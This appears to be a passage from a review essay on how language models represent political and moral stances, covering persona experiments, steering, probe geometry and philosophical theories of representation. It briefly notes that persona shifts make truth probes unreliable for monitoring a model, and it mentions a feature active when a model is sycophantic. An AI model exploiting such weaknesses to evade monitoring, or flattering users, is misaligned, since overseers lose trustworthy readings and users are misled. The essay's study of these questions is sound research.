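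Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, looked directly for changes in how words relate to each other. They told Llama 3.1 8B to "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican", and compared these conditions with a helpful-assistant prompt and with no prompt. In each condition, they put about 9,500 common words into questions such as "What does 'lawyer' mean to you?" and recorded the last token's activation at a layer three quarters of the way through the model.

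They also built 33 axes of meaning, such as good–bad and soft–hard, separately in each condition. Each axis was the difference between antonyms, averaged over ten pairs, as in Kozlowski and Boutyline's study of off-target effects without personas.

With no prompt, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was almost uncorrelated with its position on the good–bad axis (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" (0.75), while under the conservative persona, words nearer "conservative" were nearer "good" (0.79). The helpful-assistant prompt produced a weak association between "liberal" and "good" (0.21).

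The cosine similarities between the axes changed too:

| Ends of the two axes | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and "us" | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| Liberal and good | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| Liberal and strong | 0.37 | −0.46 |
| Collective and successful | 0.38 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Hard and conservative | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Hard and good | −0.02 | 0.29 |

The first three rows may show party loyalty rather than a worldview. The prompts assign the model a party, so we would expect the party's label to move towards "us" and "good". The other rows are closer to Michael Freeden's idea of an ideology as an arrangement of concepts, because "collective", "hard" and "successful" do not name a side. These changes are smaller, but they fit earlier research on how liberals and conservatives differ over equality, individualism and toughness.

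Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven more models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each model and each of the 528 pairs of axes, they subtracted the similarity under the conservative persona from the similarity under the liberal one. The resulting patterns had an average correlation of 0.84 between models. The researchers also trained word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, on about 69 million words of liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails and the same amount of conservative text. The differences between the two sets of word vectors had an average correlation of 0.64 with the differences between the personas.

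A few pairs of axes may strongly influence these correlations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average change was about 0.10, but the five largest changes on the liberal–conservative axis were between 0.76 and 1.00. Repeating the comparison without that axis would show whether the models' results also agree on the other axes. The researchers chose the word2vec settings after trying several, so the 0.64 figure may be somewhat too high.

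Their steering experiment tested whether the changed relations affect the model's behaviour. They steered along one axis while the model rated words on another, for example by pushing towards "soft" while it chose between "good" and "bad". When two axes were more closely aligned under the liberal persona than under the conservative one, steering along one also tended to shift ratings on the other more under the liberal persona. The correlation between the two differences was 0.69.

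The personas shared most of the structure. The liberal persona's own axes predicted its off-target effects with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the helpful assistant's axes and 0.44 for the conservative persona's. The 0.69 may also have a simpler explanation. If the researchers steered each persona with its own version of an axis, a version that already leaned towards "good" could raise ratings of "good" under any persona. Steering both personas with the same vector would test whether they process it differently.

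### What an added vector can and cannot do

The changes in the table show that, at the layer where Kozlowski and colleagues measured it, a persona is not only a fixed vector added to every activation. As the first section showed, adding the same vector to two activations leaves the difference between them unchanged. Each of the 33 axes is an average of such differences, so if the liberal prompt only added a fixed vector p to every activation at that layer, the axes and the angles between them would stay the same.

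The correlations of 0.75 and 0.79 are less conclusive because they use each word's cosine similarity to an axis, which depends on the length of the word's activation. For example, a vector p might move two words from zero to 6 on both the liberal and good axes. If the resulting activations have lengths of 10 and 12, the first word has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with both axes and the second has 0.5. The word that scores higher on "liberal" also scores higher on "good", even though p moved both words by the same amount. If p pointed towards "conservative" and "good", the correlation would be negative. Differences in length could therefore produce some of this pattern, but they cannot explain the changed angles between the axes.

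A single added vector can change relations between concepts in later layers, because those layers are not linear. Suppose that the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for the word "liberal" and −1 for "conservative", and the second is 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". A third coordinate, p, is 1 for a liberal persona, −1 for a conservative persona and 0 for no persona. All other coordinates are zero. Subtracting the activation for "conservative" from the one for "liberal" gives (2, 0) in the first two coordinates, and subtracting "bad" from "good" gives (0, 2). These two axes are the same at this layer for every persona, because p cancels in the subtraction.

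Now suppose that the next layer adds |first coordinate + p| − 1 to the second coordinate. Two ordinary artificial neurons can compute this. For "liberal" under the liberal persona, the layer adds |1 + 1| − 1 = 1, and for "conservative" it adds |−1 + 1| − 1 = −1. The axes become:

| Persona | Liberal–conservative axis | Good–bad axis | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 |
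| Liberal | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | 0.71 |
| Conservative | (2, −2) | (0, 2) | −0.71 |

The persona began as a position along one direction, and one layer later it had reversed the relation between two concepts. The single-direction view could thus be true of an early layer while the changed-relations view is true of a later one. Kozlowski and colleagues' data are compatible with this. In the earliest layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the liberal and good axes was weak and similar under every prompt, and the opposite correlations appeared only about halfway through the model. But the data could also fit a prompt that affected each word differently from the start and took several layers to have a visible effect.

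### An experiment that could decide

To separate these possibilities, a researcher could find the average effect of the liberal prompt and add it without the prompt:

1. At an early layer, compute the average difference between activations with the liberal prompt and without it, using half of the words. This gives one vector, p.
2. Remove the prompt, add p to the activations for the other words, and let the model continue.
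3. At a later layer, rebuild the 33 axes and compare their angles with those that the actual prompt produces.

If adding p changes the angles in the same way as the prompt does, one direction is enough to cause the whole rearrangement. Otherwise, the prompt must affect different words differently. The researcher should also try adding p at several layers, because later layers can normally attend to the prompt, and adding p once would not replace that. Adding random vectors and the vector for an unrelated persona, such as a pirate, would show whether any disturbance changes the angles.

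Kozlowski and colleagues did not run this experiment. The closest one is in Cheng and Kriegeskorte's *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026), which used prompts that set a task instead of a persona. In one test, the researchers gave three language models the same stories after either the question "What topic is this text about?" or "What emotion does this text express?" They then looked for a rule to turn the activations for the first question into those for the second, starting with adding a fixed vector and moving on to more flexible rules, such as rotating and stretching the space. They replaced the activation at one layer with the transformed one and let the model answer. They ran similar tests on three models that also process images.

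The added vector explained the largest share of the change in activations, and it was often enough to make the model answer the second question. But because it leaves the differences between activations unchanged, it could not alter the distances between the stories. The first rule that nearly reproduced those distances was an affine map,

f(h) = Mh + b

where h is an activation, M is a matrix that can mix the coordinates and b is a fixed vector. Under this rule, the difference between two activations h and h′ becomes M(h − h′), so angles can change. In the example above, a matrix that adds the first coordinate to the second turns the axis (2, 0) into (2, 2). The affine map also brought the models' answers closer to those they gave after the second question, and a more complicated, non-linear rule was only slightly better at reproducing the distances.

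A persona might work the same way, with an added vector accounting for most of the change and a matrix accounting for the rearrangement. A worldview would then be a single transformation applied to every concept, which is simpler than a separate change for each concept but more complex than a direction. Cheng and Kriegeskorte compared distances at the layer where they made the change. They did not report whether later layers rebuilt the distances after receiving only the added vector, so their results don't settle whether a vector alone would be enough.

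Ordinary context can act much more like an added vector. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) took passages of web text that ended in a day of the week and replaced the day with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly shifted the activations for all seven days together. Subtracting the average of the seven activations for each passage reduced the spread within each day by about two thirds. The political prompts seem to do more than add a vector, but the comparison is imperfect because Gupta and colleagues measured activations at the day itself, while Kozlowski and colleagues measured them after a question about the word.

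### Fixed directions with changing readings

If context changes the relations between concepts, a direction fitted in one context may give different readings in another. Kozlowski and colleagues collected 9,192 uncontroversial statements and 8,000 descriptions of actions. They trained probes for truth and morality on part of each set while the model had no persona, and kept the rest for testing. They then applied these probes to disputed claims while the model played a liberal or a conservative.

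For claims that liberals tend to accept, a linear probe gave a median probability of truth of 86% with no prompt, 98% under the liberal persona, and well below 50% under the conservative persona. For disputed actions that conservatives tend to accept, three kinds of probe gave median probabilities of being acceptable of 3 to 21% under the liberal persona and 67 to 97% under the conservative one. On uncontroversial statements, accuracy stayed high under both personas, except that the accuracy of a probe based on a sparse autoencoder fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

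Switching from the liberal to the conservative persona lowered the scores of liberal claims and raised those of conservative claims. Adding a vector p to the activations can't explain this either. A linear probe multiplies the activation by fixed weights w, so adding p would change every score by the same amount, w·p.

However, the probes may have learned to detect what the current speaker would affirm rather than what is true. For uncontroversial statements, what is true and what the assistant would say are almost always the same, so a probe trained on them could learn either. If the probes detect what the speaker would affirm, their direction meant the same thing throughout, and the readings changed because a conservative character affirms different claims. The model's own answers changed in a similar way to the readings. For example, it rarely denied climate change even as a conservative,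 and many of the conservative claims still scored as untrue under that persona. The results are therefore a serious problem for anyone who uses such probes to monitor a model, but only indirect evidence of how it encodes a worldview.

Lampinen and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of explanation. Their first directions, for factual and for ethical answers, both reversed when a user said it was "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers, which suggested that the directions tracked the expected answer. The researchers therefore included such examples when they fitted the factual direction described in the first section. That direction reversed after the conversation about machine consciousness and also after one in which the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma 3 27B's own accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, while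 its accuracy on general science fell only from 99% to 95%.

They measured the reversal by subtracting the score of the wrong answer from the score of the right one:

margin = sum over questions of (score of right answer − score of wrong answer)

Any effect that a conversation has equally on both answers cancels out, so the reversal must come from something more specific. It also occurred when the researchers discussed consciousness with Gemma itself instead of replaying somebody else's conversation. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, possibly because it was worse at following the conversation.

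The margin also partly recovered from its reversal when a user told the model that it was being evaluated and the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras. Such quick changes fit the researchers' view that the reversals come from role-play. A steering direction that normally made the model say yes made it say no after the conversation about chakras, but kept its usual effect after the one about consciousness. A researcher who finds a stance direction in short prompts should therefore test it again in long conversations, especially ones about the stance.

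Much milder changes of context also affect truth directions. Poulis and colleagues found that asking a model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the direction of a truth probe and could make it work better on other factual statements. By their account, *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) mainly showed that putting a premise before a statement can change a probe's truth score for it.

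Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far the direction turns when context is added. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for a false response from the activation for a true one, with and without a relevant passage. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the two differences were almost perpendicular in early layers and much closer in direction in the middle layers. In later layers, the angle between them either stayed about the same or grew again. The angle was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed. Irrelevant text also changed the geometry, though generally less, so only part of the turn reflects what the passage says about the statement.

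### Planes and curves

The relations between concepts are one alternative to a single direction. Another is that the stance itself occupies several dimensions. Two directions define a plane, and more directions define a larger subspace. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, compared ways of representing concepts with many members, such as animals, countries and days. They also tested affine subspaces, which are subspaces moved away from zero:

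point = Lq + b

Here the columns of L are the directions, q sets how far to move along each, and b is the fixed starting point. Affine subspaces were more reliable for steering than single directions across six concepts and four models. Most of the advantage came from a better starting point b, which put activations in the right region, rather than from the choice of directions. No method was consistently better than a written prompt.

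The standard example of a curved encoding is the days of the week, which some models arrange in order around a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0), each later day is about 51 degrees further around. The first coordinate alone is then 1.00 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. No single line can preserve the order of the week, because a circle returns to its starting point.

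A linear probe can still identify each day. Only Monday is above 0.8 on the first coordinate, and other lines pick out the other days. A linear probe can therefore be perfectly accurate even when the encoding is curved. Steering would be a better test, because the step from one day to the next is a rotation. Adding the step from Monday to Tuesday, (−0.38, 0.78), to Thursday moves the activation further from Friday.

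*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported evidence that the circle is continuous. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

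They then steered the model halfway from one day towards the next while it predicted a time of day. The predicted time changed by about a minute, whereas steering equally far along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. When they steered around the circle at an early layer, the output hardly changed near each day and then changed quickly between days. The model seems to have seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle, with no meaning attached to the points between them.

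A curve in the activations may also come from the training text. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress lists of which words occur together in Wikipedia articles. The months of the year formed a circle, because neighbouring months occur with similar words and each season has its own vocabulary. The same circle appeared when they analysed the word lists without a network.

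Linear encodings are probably still the more common kind. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) splits the activations of three models into a roughly linear part and a curved part. The linear part held most of the interpretable content, except in tasks already known to involve curves. However, the tool used to interpret the activations translates them into words by a linear calculation, so it may miss information in the curved part.

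### What a curved stance would look like

These encodings would leave different traces in an experiment on several political or philosophical groups:

| Encoding | Average activations of the groups | Axes built under each persona | Adding one vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | Lie along a line | Keep their angles | Moves any text along the same stance |
| Several dimensions | Spread over a plane or larger space | Keep their angles | Changes some opinions and leaves others |
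| A curve | Intermediate groups lie off the line between the extremes | Keep their angles | Can lead to points that no text produces |
| Changed relations | Could have any arrangement | Change their angles | Fails unless later layers do the rest |

A researcher needs at least three groups to tell the first three apart, because two averages always lie on a line. The groups' averages should also keep the same arrangement on topics the researcher did not use to find it.

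Suppose a model encodes how far right a writer is on one coordinate and how much the writer distrusts institutions on another. If writers on the far left and far right are distrustful and centrists are not, the average positions might be (−1, 1) for the far left, (0, 0) for the centre and (1, 1) for the far right. These three averages lie on a curve. Steering in a straight line from the far left to the far right passes through (0, 1), which represents a distrustful centrist, and misses the ordinary centrist at (0, 0).

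The model might instead have two separate linear features that happen to go together in its training text, as in Prieto and colleagues' example, so this pattern alone would not show that the stance is curved. To tell which is the case, a researcher would need texts by distrustful centrists and by radicals who trust institutions. If the centrists' activations fall at (0, 1) and the radicals' at (−1, 0) or (1, 0), and the model continues the texts accordingly, the model represents the stance on a plane with two independent directions. If the activations stay near the curve and the model treats a distrustful centrist as a radical, the curve is the better description.

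The researcher should also test the points between groups, as Gupta and colleagues did with days of the week. Moving gradually from a socialist position to a liberal one might produce increasingly moderate answers, or the model might keep answering as a socialist until it suddenly switches. A writer torn between the two may not be halfway between them. When a sentence said that a flight left "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation usually stayed in line with one of the two days but moved towards the centre of the circle. An undecided writer might likewise look like a weak socialist or a weak liberal, and averaging many such writers would give a midpoint that doesn't represent any of them.

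## What decides which concept a direction stands for?

Knowing whether a stance is encoded along a line, a plane or a curve would not establish what the encoding stands for. A direction that separates consequentialist from duty-based writing might stand for consequentialism, the style consequentialists usually write in, or the tradition they belong to. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes an internal state stand for one thing rather than another that occurs with it. Their theories imply different tests, which can give different answers for the same direction.

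Suppose a researcher has 100 texts, half by consequentialists and half by writers who base ethics on duties. Most of the consequentialists write in a cost–benefit style, full of totals and comparisons:

| | Cost–benefit style | Other styles |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 45 | 5 |
| Duty-based | 5 | 45 |

Text scores high on the direction if it is consequentialist, written in the cost–benefit style, or both. A single direction can produce this pattern if each property moves the activation one unit along it and a position of 1 or more counts as high.

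### Information and the disjunction problem

On the simplest theories, a state stands for whatever it carries information about, or for whatever normally causes it. Interpretability researchers often reason this way. As Chalmers notes, if a unit in a network typically fires in response to cats, they take that as a sign that it represents cats.

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske set a strict standard. A signal carries the information that something is so only if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability that it is so is 1. Of the 55 texts with a high reading, 50 are consequentialist and 50 are in the cost–benefit style:

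- P(consequentialist | high) = 50/55 ≈ 0.91
- P(cost–benefit style | high) = 50/55 ≈ 0.91
- P(either or both | high) = 1

By this standard, a high reading carries only the information that a text is consequentialist *or* in the cost–benefit style. Mutual information, a looser measure, is how much knowing the reading reduces uncertainty about a property on average. It is 0.76 bits for both the stance and the style, and 0.99 bits for the disjunction, so the reading is still most informative about the disjunction.

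This is a case of the disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor raised against such theories. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) illustrates it with a horse that, in poor light, triggers the brain activity that dogs normally trigger. We want to call this an error, but if a state stands for whatever causes it, the activity stands for "dog, or horse in poor light" and is correct. By the same reasoning, the high reading for a duty-based memo written in the cost–benefit style would be correct.

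Dretske's reply doesn't help here. He held that a state gets its content during a learning period and can be wrong afterwards, but the training texts already included mismatched cases. Fodor proposed instead that the wrong causes depend on the right ones. Horses trigger the "dog" state only because dogs do, whereas dogs would trigger it even if horses did not. On this account, the direction would stand for consequentialism if the model responds to the style only because it has learned to treat it as a sign of the stance.

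A researcher could test this by further training two copies of the model, one to remove the direction's response to the stance and the other to remove its response to the style. If the direction stands for the stance, the first copy should lose both responses and the second only its response to the style. If each response remains without the other, Fodor's account gives no reason to think the direction stands for the stance rather than the style, or the reverse. The test is crude, because further training may change much else in the model.

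Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone has solved the problem. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* describes a conversation in which three philosophers linked to Rutgers University, where Fodor taught, thought nobody had. The post's author replied that Dretske, Fodor and others had made important progress.

Frances Egan is sceptical in a different way. Neuroscientists describe some brain activity as representing faces, although it correlates equally well with face-like shapes or two dots above a curved line. According to *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, which defends the explanatory role of content, Egan argues that researchers choose "face" only because it is the most intuitive label. A researcher who labels a direction "consequentialism" without testing it on mismatched texts could be choosing that label for the same reason.

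### Inferences and possession conditions

Chalmers observes that information-based accounts seem to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Consequentialism is also abstract, and it may be easier to identify by what it implies. On inferential-role accounts, the inferences a concept takes part in determine which concept it is.

In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Christopher Peacocke made this precise with possession conditions, which state what someone must do to have a concept. To have the concept *and*, a thinker must find it compelling to infer "p and q" from p together with q, and to infer each of them from "p and q". The thinker must not need any further reason to do so. A similar condition for accepting act consequentialism, which judges each act by its results, might require both of these inferences:

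- from "this act would do the most good overall" to "this act is right"
- from "this act is right" to "no alternative would do more good overall"

Steering along the direction should then strengthen both inferences on unfamiliar subjects. It doesn't matter whether the model also mentions Bentham more often, because neither inference involves him.

A Kantian professor can understand consequentialism without finding these inferences compelling. The researcher should therefore ask each question twice, once beginning "According to consequentialism" and once without those words. A direction that affects only the answers to the first version may represent the model's understanding of the theory rather than its default moral judgments.

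The main objection is that there is no principled way to choose which inferences determine a concept's content. If all of them do, the content of each thought depends on all the others, a view called holism. *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) gives the example that what I mean by "That's a dog" would depend on what I mean by "That's a lightbulb". Fodor and Ernest Lepore argue that holism would make communication and psychological explanation impossible, because no two people share all their beliefs. It would also mean that learning one new fact about charities would change a model's concept of consequentialism.

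Peacocke avoids holism by letting only a few inferences define a concept, but Fodor and Lepore doubt that anyone can separate these from inferences that merely reflect beliefs about the world. Philosophers disagree in this way about what defines consequentialism. Some require the theory to count everyone's welfare equally, while others also use the name for theories that count only the agent's own welfare. A researcher can choose a definition before the experiment and test whether a direction fits it, but the result won't settle which definition is right.

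Another reply is that two thinkers need only have similar concepts. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, object that similarity can't replace identity. A man in a coma on his deathbed is in a state similar to death, but he is not dead. Someone who wants a diamond may not want an imitation. Things are always similar in some respect, and explaining what a person does may depend on which respect.

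This point applies to moral theories. Act and rule consequentialism are similar in most respects but often give different verdicts on the secret transplant, so we can't predict the verdict just from knowing that a direction stands for "something like consequentialism".

### Function and the usage of a community

According to teleological accounts, what a state represents depends on what it is for. Ruth Millikan explained this purpose through natural selection in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). On her account, a state represents the condition that had to hold for its users to succeed in the way that led to their survival. A state can misrepresent because it can fail to do what it is for.

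Language models did not evolve, but *The Concept of Representation in ML* points out that evolution is not the only source of functions. Shea describes a family of theories in which learning is also a source. On these theories, a representation is an internal state that helps the system perform a task because it correlates or corresponds with something in the world and takes part in internal processes.

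Language models are first trained to predict the next token, so a researcher could remove the direction and see which predictions get worse. The direction's function probably concerns the stance if these are mostly verdicts such as "permissible", the style if they are words such as "overall" or "total", and the tradition if they are names such as "Bentham". Repeating the test on versions of the model saved during training would show whether the direction already improved those predictions while it was forming.

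The standard objection is that natural selection alone may not settle what a signal stands for. Frogs snap at flies and also at small dark pellets. In their evolutionary past, small dark moving things were usually flies, so the frog's signal could stand for flies or for small dark things. Millikan answers by looking at the systems that use the signal. Snapping helped frogs survive only when it got them food, so the signal stands for food. Similarly, a predicted verdict is likely to match the text only if the model is right about the author's stance, and a model would have done better on the ten mismatched texts if it could tell stance from style.

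A model's function may also change during training. Harding explains in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that models are pre-trained and later tuned with different objectives, and that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt also counts as training. A direction could first help a model predict what consequentialist authors write and later help it choose its own answers as an assistant.

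Tyler Burge argued in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) that content also depends on how other people use words. His example is a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. Because arthritis affects only joints, he has a false belief about arthritis. If the same man, with the same bodily history, lived in a community that used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, his belief would be about something else and might well be true.

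On this view, a direction could stand for consequentialism in the philosophers' sense even if some of the model's answers about consequentialism are wrong. If the model answers that every consequentialist must approve of the transplant, that is a mistake about consequentialism, like the man's mistake about arthritis. One possible sign that the direction has this meaning is deference, which a researcher could test by giving the model a reference-work entry that includes rule consequentialism and checking whether its answers change to match and whether it uses the same direction for the wider theory.

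One objection is that communities have conventions for words, not for directions in activation space. A direction might still inherit its content from the word "consequentialism" if the model uses that direction to process the word, and Chalmers thinks language models arguably inherit meanings from natural language. He also distinguishes *wide* content, which depends on the environment, from *narrow* content, which depends only on a system's internal states. Narrow content may be enough to predict what a model will conclude.

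### Positions in a space of similarities

Paul Churchland's state-space semantics is closer to how researchers already think about activations. In his account, a concept is a position or region in a space, and concepts are similar if they are close together. A simple space for faces might have three dimensions, one of which is nose width, although Churchland thinks the space people use probably has at least twenty.

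Fodor and Lepore object that this defines similarity only within one space. If you know how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara and I have never heard of Guadalajara, your concept of Nebraska has a position on a dimension that mine lacks, and the theory does not define how similar the two concepts are. They also ask what gives the dimensions their meaning. If the dimensions get it from having the right causes, Fodor and Lepore see no reason why causes should not fix the content of every other concept too.

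Laakso and Cottrell replied that two spaces can represent things in the same way without having the same dimensions, as long as the distances between points match. To compare two networks, they calculate the distance between each pair of inputs' activations in each network, then correlate the two lists of distances. With m inputs, each list has m(m − 1)/2 distances, so four moral theories would give six. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly rescaling either space doesn't change the correlation.

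The researchers tested this on small networks trained to sort colour samples into five categories. They trained five networks on each of four numerical codes for the same samples. Correlations between networks trained on the same code were above 0.87. Between networks trained on different codes, the correlations were above 0.8 for three of the codes and somewhat lower for the fourth, which was almost unrelated to the others. Two of those three codes were nearly equivalent, but the third had a correlation of only about 0.6 with them, so training had made the networks more alike than their inputs.

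Fodor and Lepore answered that this compares brain states, not meanings. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, whereas those of a semantic space are properties such as hardness. Even matching positions on the same properties may not give two people the same concept. They could agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but if one of them also thinks that rocks are more alive than turtles, their concepts of a rock would differ.

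This example is a stronger objection to Churchland's use of the result than to the method itself. Churchland proposed comparing a smaller space with the matching part of a larger one, which would leave out the extra dimension. Laakso and Cottrell measure distances in the whole space, so a belief that rocks are alive should show up if the inputs include enough animals. The more general objection remains, because if each moral theory in a collection has its own style, a model that encodes only the styles can have the same distances as one that encodes the theories.

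Neuroscientists use a similar method called representational similarity analysis, and Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed how it can lead to wrong conclusions about the mechanisms of complex systems. Before comparing models, a researcher should therefore balance the styles across theories and check that consequentialist texts in different styles lie closer together than texts in the same style that defend different theories.

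In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), Peter Gärdenfors added that the region for a natural concept has to be convex, meaning that anything between two examples is also an example. This rules out some disjunctions. For example, if one dimension measures how consequentialist a text is, from 0 to 1, and another measures how much it uses the cost–benefit style, also from 0 to 1, then the region "above 0.6 on either dimension" is not convex. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5).

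The example direction still passes, because it gives a high reading whenever the two numbers add up to at least 1, which includes (0.5, 0.5). The region above any threshold on a linear probe is convex, since a point between two others gets a reading between theirs. On Gärdenfors's account, the direction would therefore stand for a blend of stance and style, even though it looked like a disjunction in texts that had each property fully or not at all. Partly consequentialist texts would distinguish the blend from the disjunction.

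Gärdenfors's account also depends on choosing the right dimensions, which is one of Fodor and Lepore's complaints about Churchland. He answers that some dimensions are innate, people learn others, and researchers can recover them from similarity judgments.

### Which representations count as the same?

Part of this dispute is about which differences between two spaces matter. Yao and colleagues argue that any claim about linear representation has to answer this, because a model's activations could have different coordinates without any change in what the model computes. A complete claim specifies the object in question, the procedure for finding it, the property that it is supposed to have, and the group of transformations that count as mere changes of description. The larger the group, the stronger the claim:

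| Claim about a stance | Transformations that leave it true |
|---|---|
| A linear probe with a constant term can separate the two kinds of text | Any invertible linear map, plus a shift |
| Consequentialism is nearer to Kantian ethics than to virtue ethics | Rotation, reflection, shifts and uniform scaling |
| The steering vector has a length of 5 | Rotation, reflection and shifts |

Suppose consequentialism is at (0, 0), Kantian ethics at (1, 0) and virtue ethics at (0, 2). Kantian ethics is closer to consequentialism than virtue ethics is, at a distance of 1 rather than 2. If we multiply the first coordinate by ten, the distances become 10 and 2, and virtue ethics is closer. The two arrangements are different under Laakso and Cottrell's method, but equivalent in terms of what a probe can read.

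Comparing two models tells us little if too many transformations count as mere changes of description. With 100 texts and thousands of dimensions, an invertible linear map can usually carry one model's activations exactly onto those of another model of the same width. If every such map is allowed, the two models count as representing the texts in the same way, whatever they have learned. The model's design also affects which transformations should be allowed. Inside an attention head, some changes of coordinates alter the angles between internal vectors but leave the output the same, so those angles are not facts about what the model computes.

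The choice of group determines when two models have the same arrangement, but not what that arrangement stands for. Fodor and Lepore's objection about meaning would therefore still apply if everyone agreed on the group.

### Harding's criteria

Harding draws on several of these philosophical theories to propose three criteria for when a model's activations represent a property:

- **Information:** a probe can predict the property from the activations.
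- **Use:** the model relies on that information to perform a task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

To test whether a model uses a property, a researcher changes an activation so that probes predict that property less confidently but predict other properties about as before. If the model uses the property, its output should get worse in the expected way. For example, a model that normally continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time should split its probability more evenly between "is" and "are". If it switches to "was" and "were" instead, the researcher has changed something other than grammatical number.

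For a consequentialist text, the model should become less sure of the author's verdict but keep the author's style. Pushing an activation along the example direction would fail this test because it would change the readings of both properties. Harding recommends comparing such side effects with those of random changes of the same size, and testing on inputs where the two properties are uncorrelated. If a researcher still can't change one property without the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the model represents.

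The third criterion bears on the disjunction problem. Suppose the model gives one of the duty-based texts written in a cost–benefit style a high reading and wrongly predicts that its author will approve of the transplant. The researcher then corrects the stance reading but leaves the style reading unchanged. If the prediction improves, the original reading was probably a mistake about the author's stance, whereas on the disjunctive interpretation it was correct.

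Harding's criteria apply to a particular task, so the same activations could represent a stance when the model predicts verdicts and a style when it continues an essay. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. For stances, tying representation to a task may be an advantage, since Zhang found that one kind of political direction had different effects in different tasks. The 2025 paper also argues that misrepresentation need not be a criterion, because neither representing something nor misrepresenting it explains anything by itself.

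### From concepts to beliefs

A direction that meets Harding's criteria might still stand only for a concept. Chalmers calls for *propositional* interpretability, which aims to find attitudes to whole claims, such as believing that an act is right or wanting it to happen. Ideally, researchers could log a system's beliefs, goals and probabilities over time. Probing and sparse autoencoders are better at finding concepts, although researchers have begun to decode simple claims, such as who lives in which country.

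Some directions may reflect a disposition of the model rather than stand for a concept. Researchers have found a feature in an Anthropic model that is active when the model is sycophantic. Chalmers points out that one can flatter people without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may reflect only a disposition. A direction that makes a model judge acts by their results could also reflect a disposition, which the model could have without representing consequentialism as a theory. Such a disposition would fit van Fraassen's idea of a stance as a policy quite well.

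Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for a representation to count as belief-like. All of them come in degrees:

- **Accuracy:** its readings are mostly right on claims that the model should know.
- **Coherence:** its readings are consistent across logically related claims and across different wordings.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works on different subjects.
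- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing text.

Their example of use is a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If a researcher changes how the model internally represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model should recommend something worse, such as a newspaper. Uniformity fails if a direction reverses from one subject to another, even if the reversal is predictable within each subject.

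### Can a reading on a contested claim be accurate?

Accuracy is the hardest of the four conditions to apply to philosophy. Herrmann and Levinstein restrict it to settled claims, so researchers can't use sentences like their example, "humans have free will." The same problem applies to consequentialism, since there is no agreed answer about whether it is true.

They hope that uniformity can fill the gap, so that a direction that is accurate on cities, numbers and plants might also reveal what a model believes about free will. But Levinstein and Herrmann's probe experiments showed that other properties can coincide with truth on settled claims. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give the example of "being widely believed by experts". On a contested claim, what experts widely believe can differ from what the model treats as true.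 A low reading for "consequentialism is true" might then mean only that the model has learned that most experts reject it.

Coherence can be tested without knowing the right answers. For example, we don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent system should not give a high probability to both "even" and "odd". However, a consistent Kantian and a consistent utilitarian would both pass a coherence test. Herrmann and Levinstein also considered whether to require that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training data, but rejected this because it is much harder to test than truth.

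Some claims *about* contested theories have settled answers. "Act consequentialism judges each act by its results" is true by definition, and whether a particular author is a consequentialist is often a matter of record. An accuracy condition can therefore apply to a model's understanding of a theory and its interpretation of authors, but it can't yet apply to the model's stance on whether the theory is true. If a stance is a policy, there may be no fact for it to match, and the evidence that a direction represents it has to come from coherence and use.

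### Why interpretability may need behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that internal evidence often can't distinguish one attitude from another. Their main example is the difference between believing something and *accepting* it. To accept something is to treat it as a good enough basis for action, without necessarily believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas what people accept also depends on the practical stakes. Both attitudes influence behaviour and are fairly consistent, so a direction for acceptance could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions.

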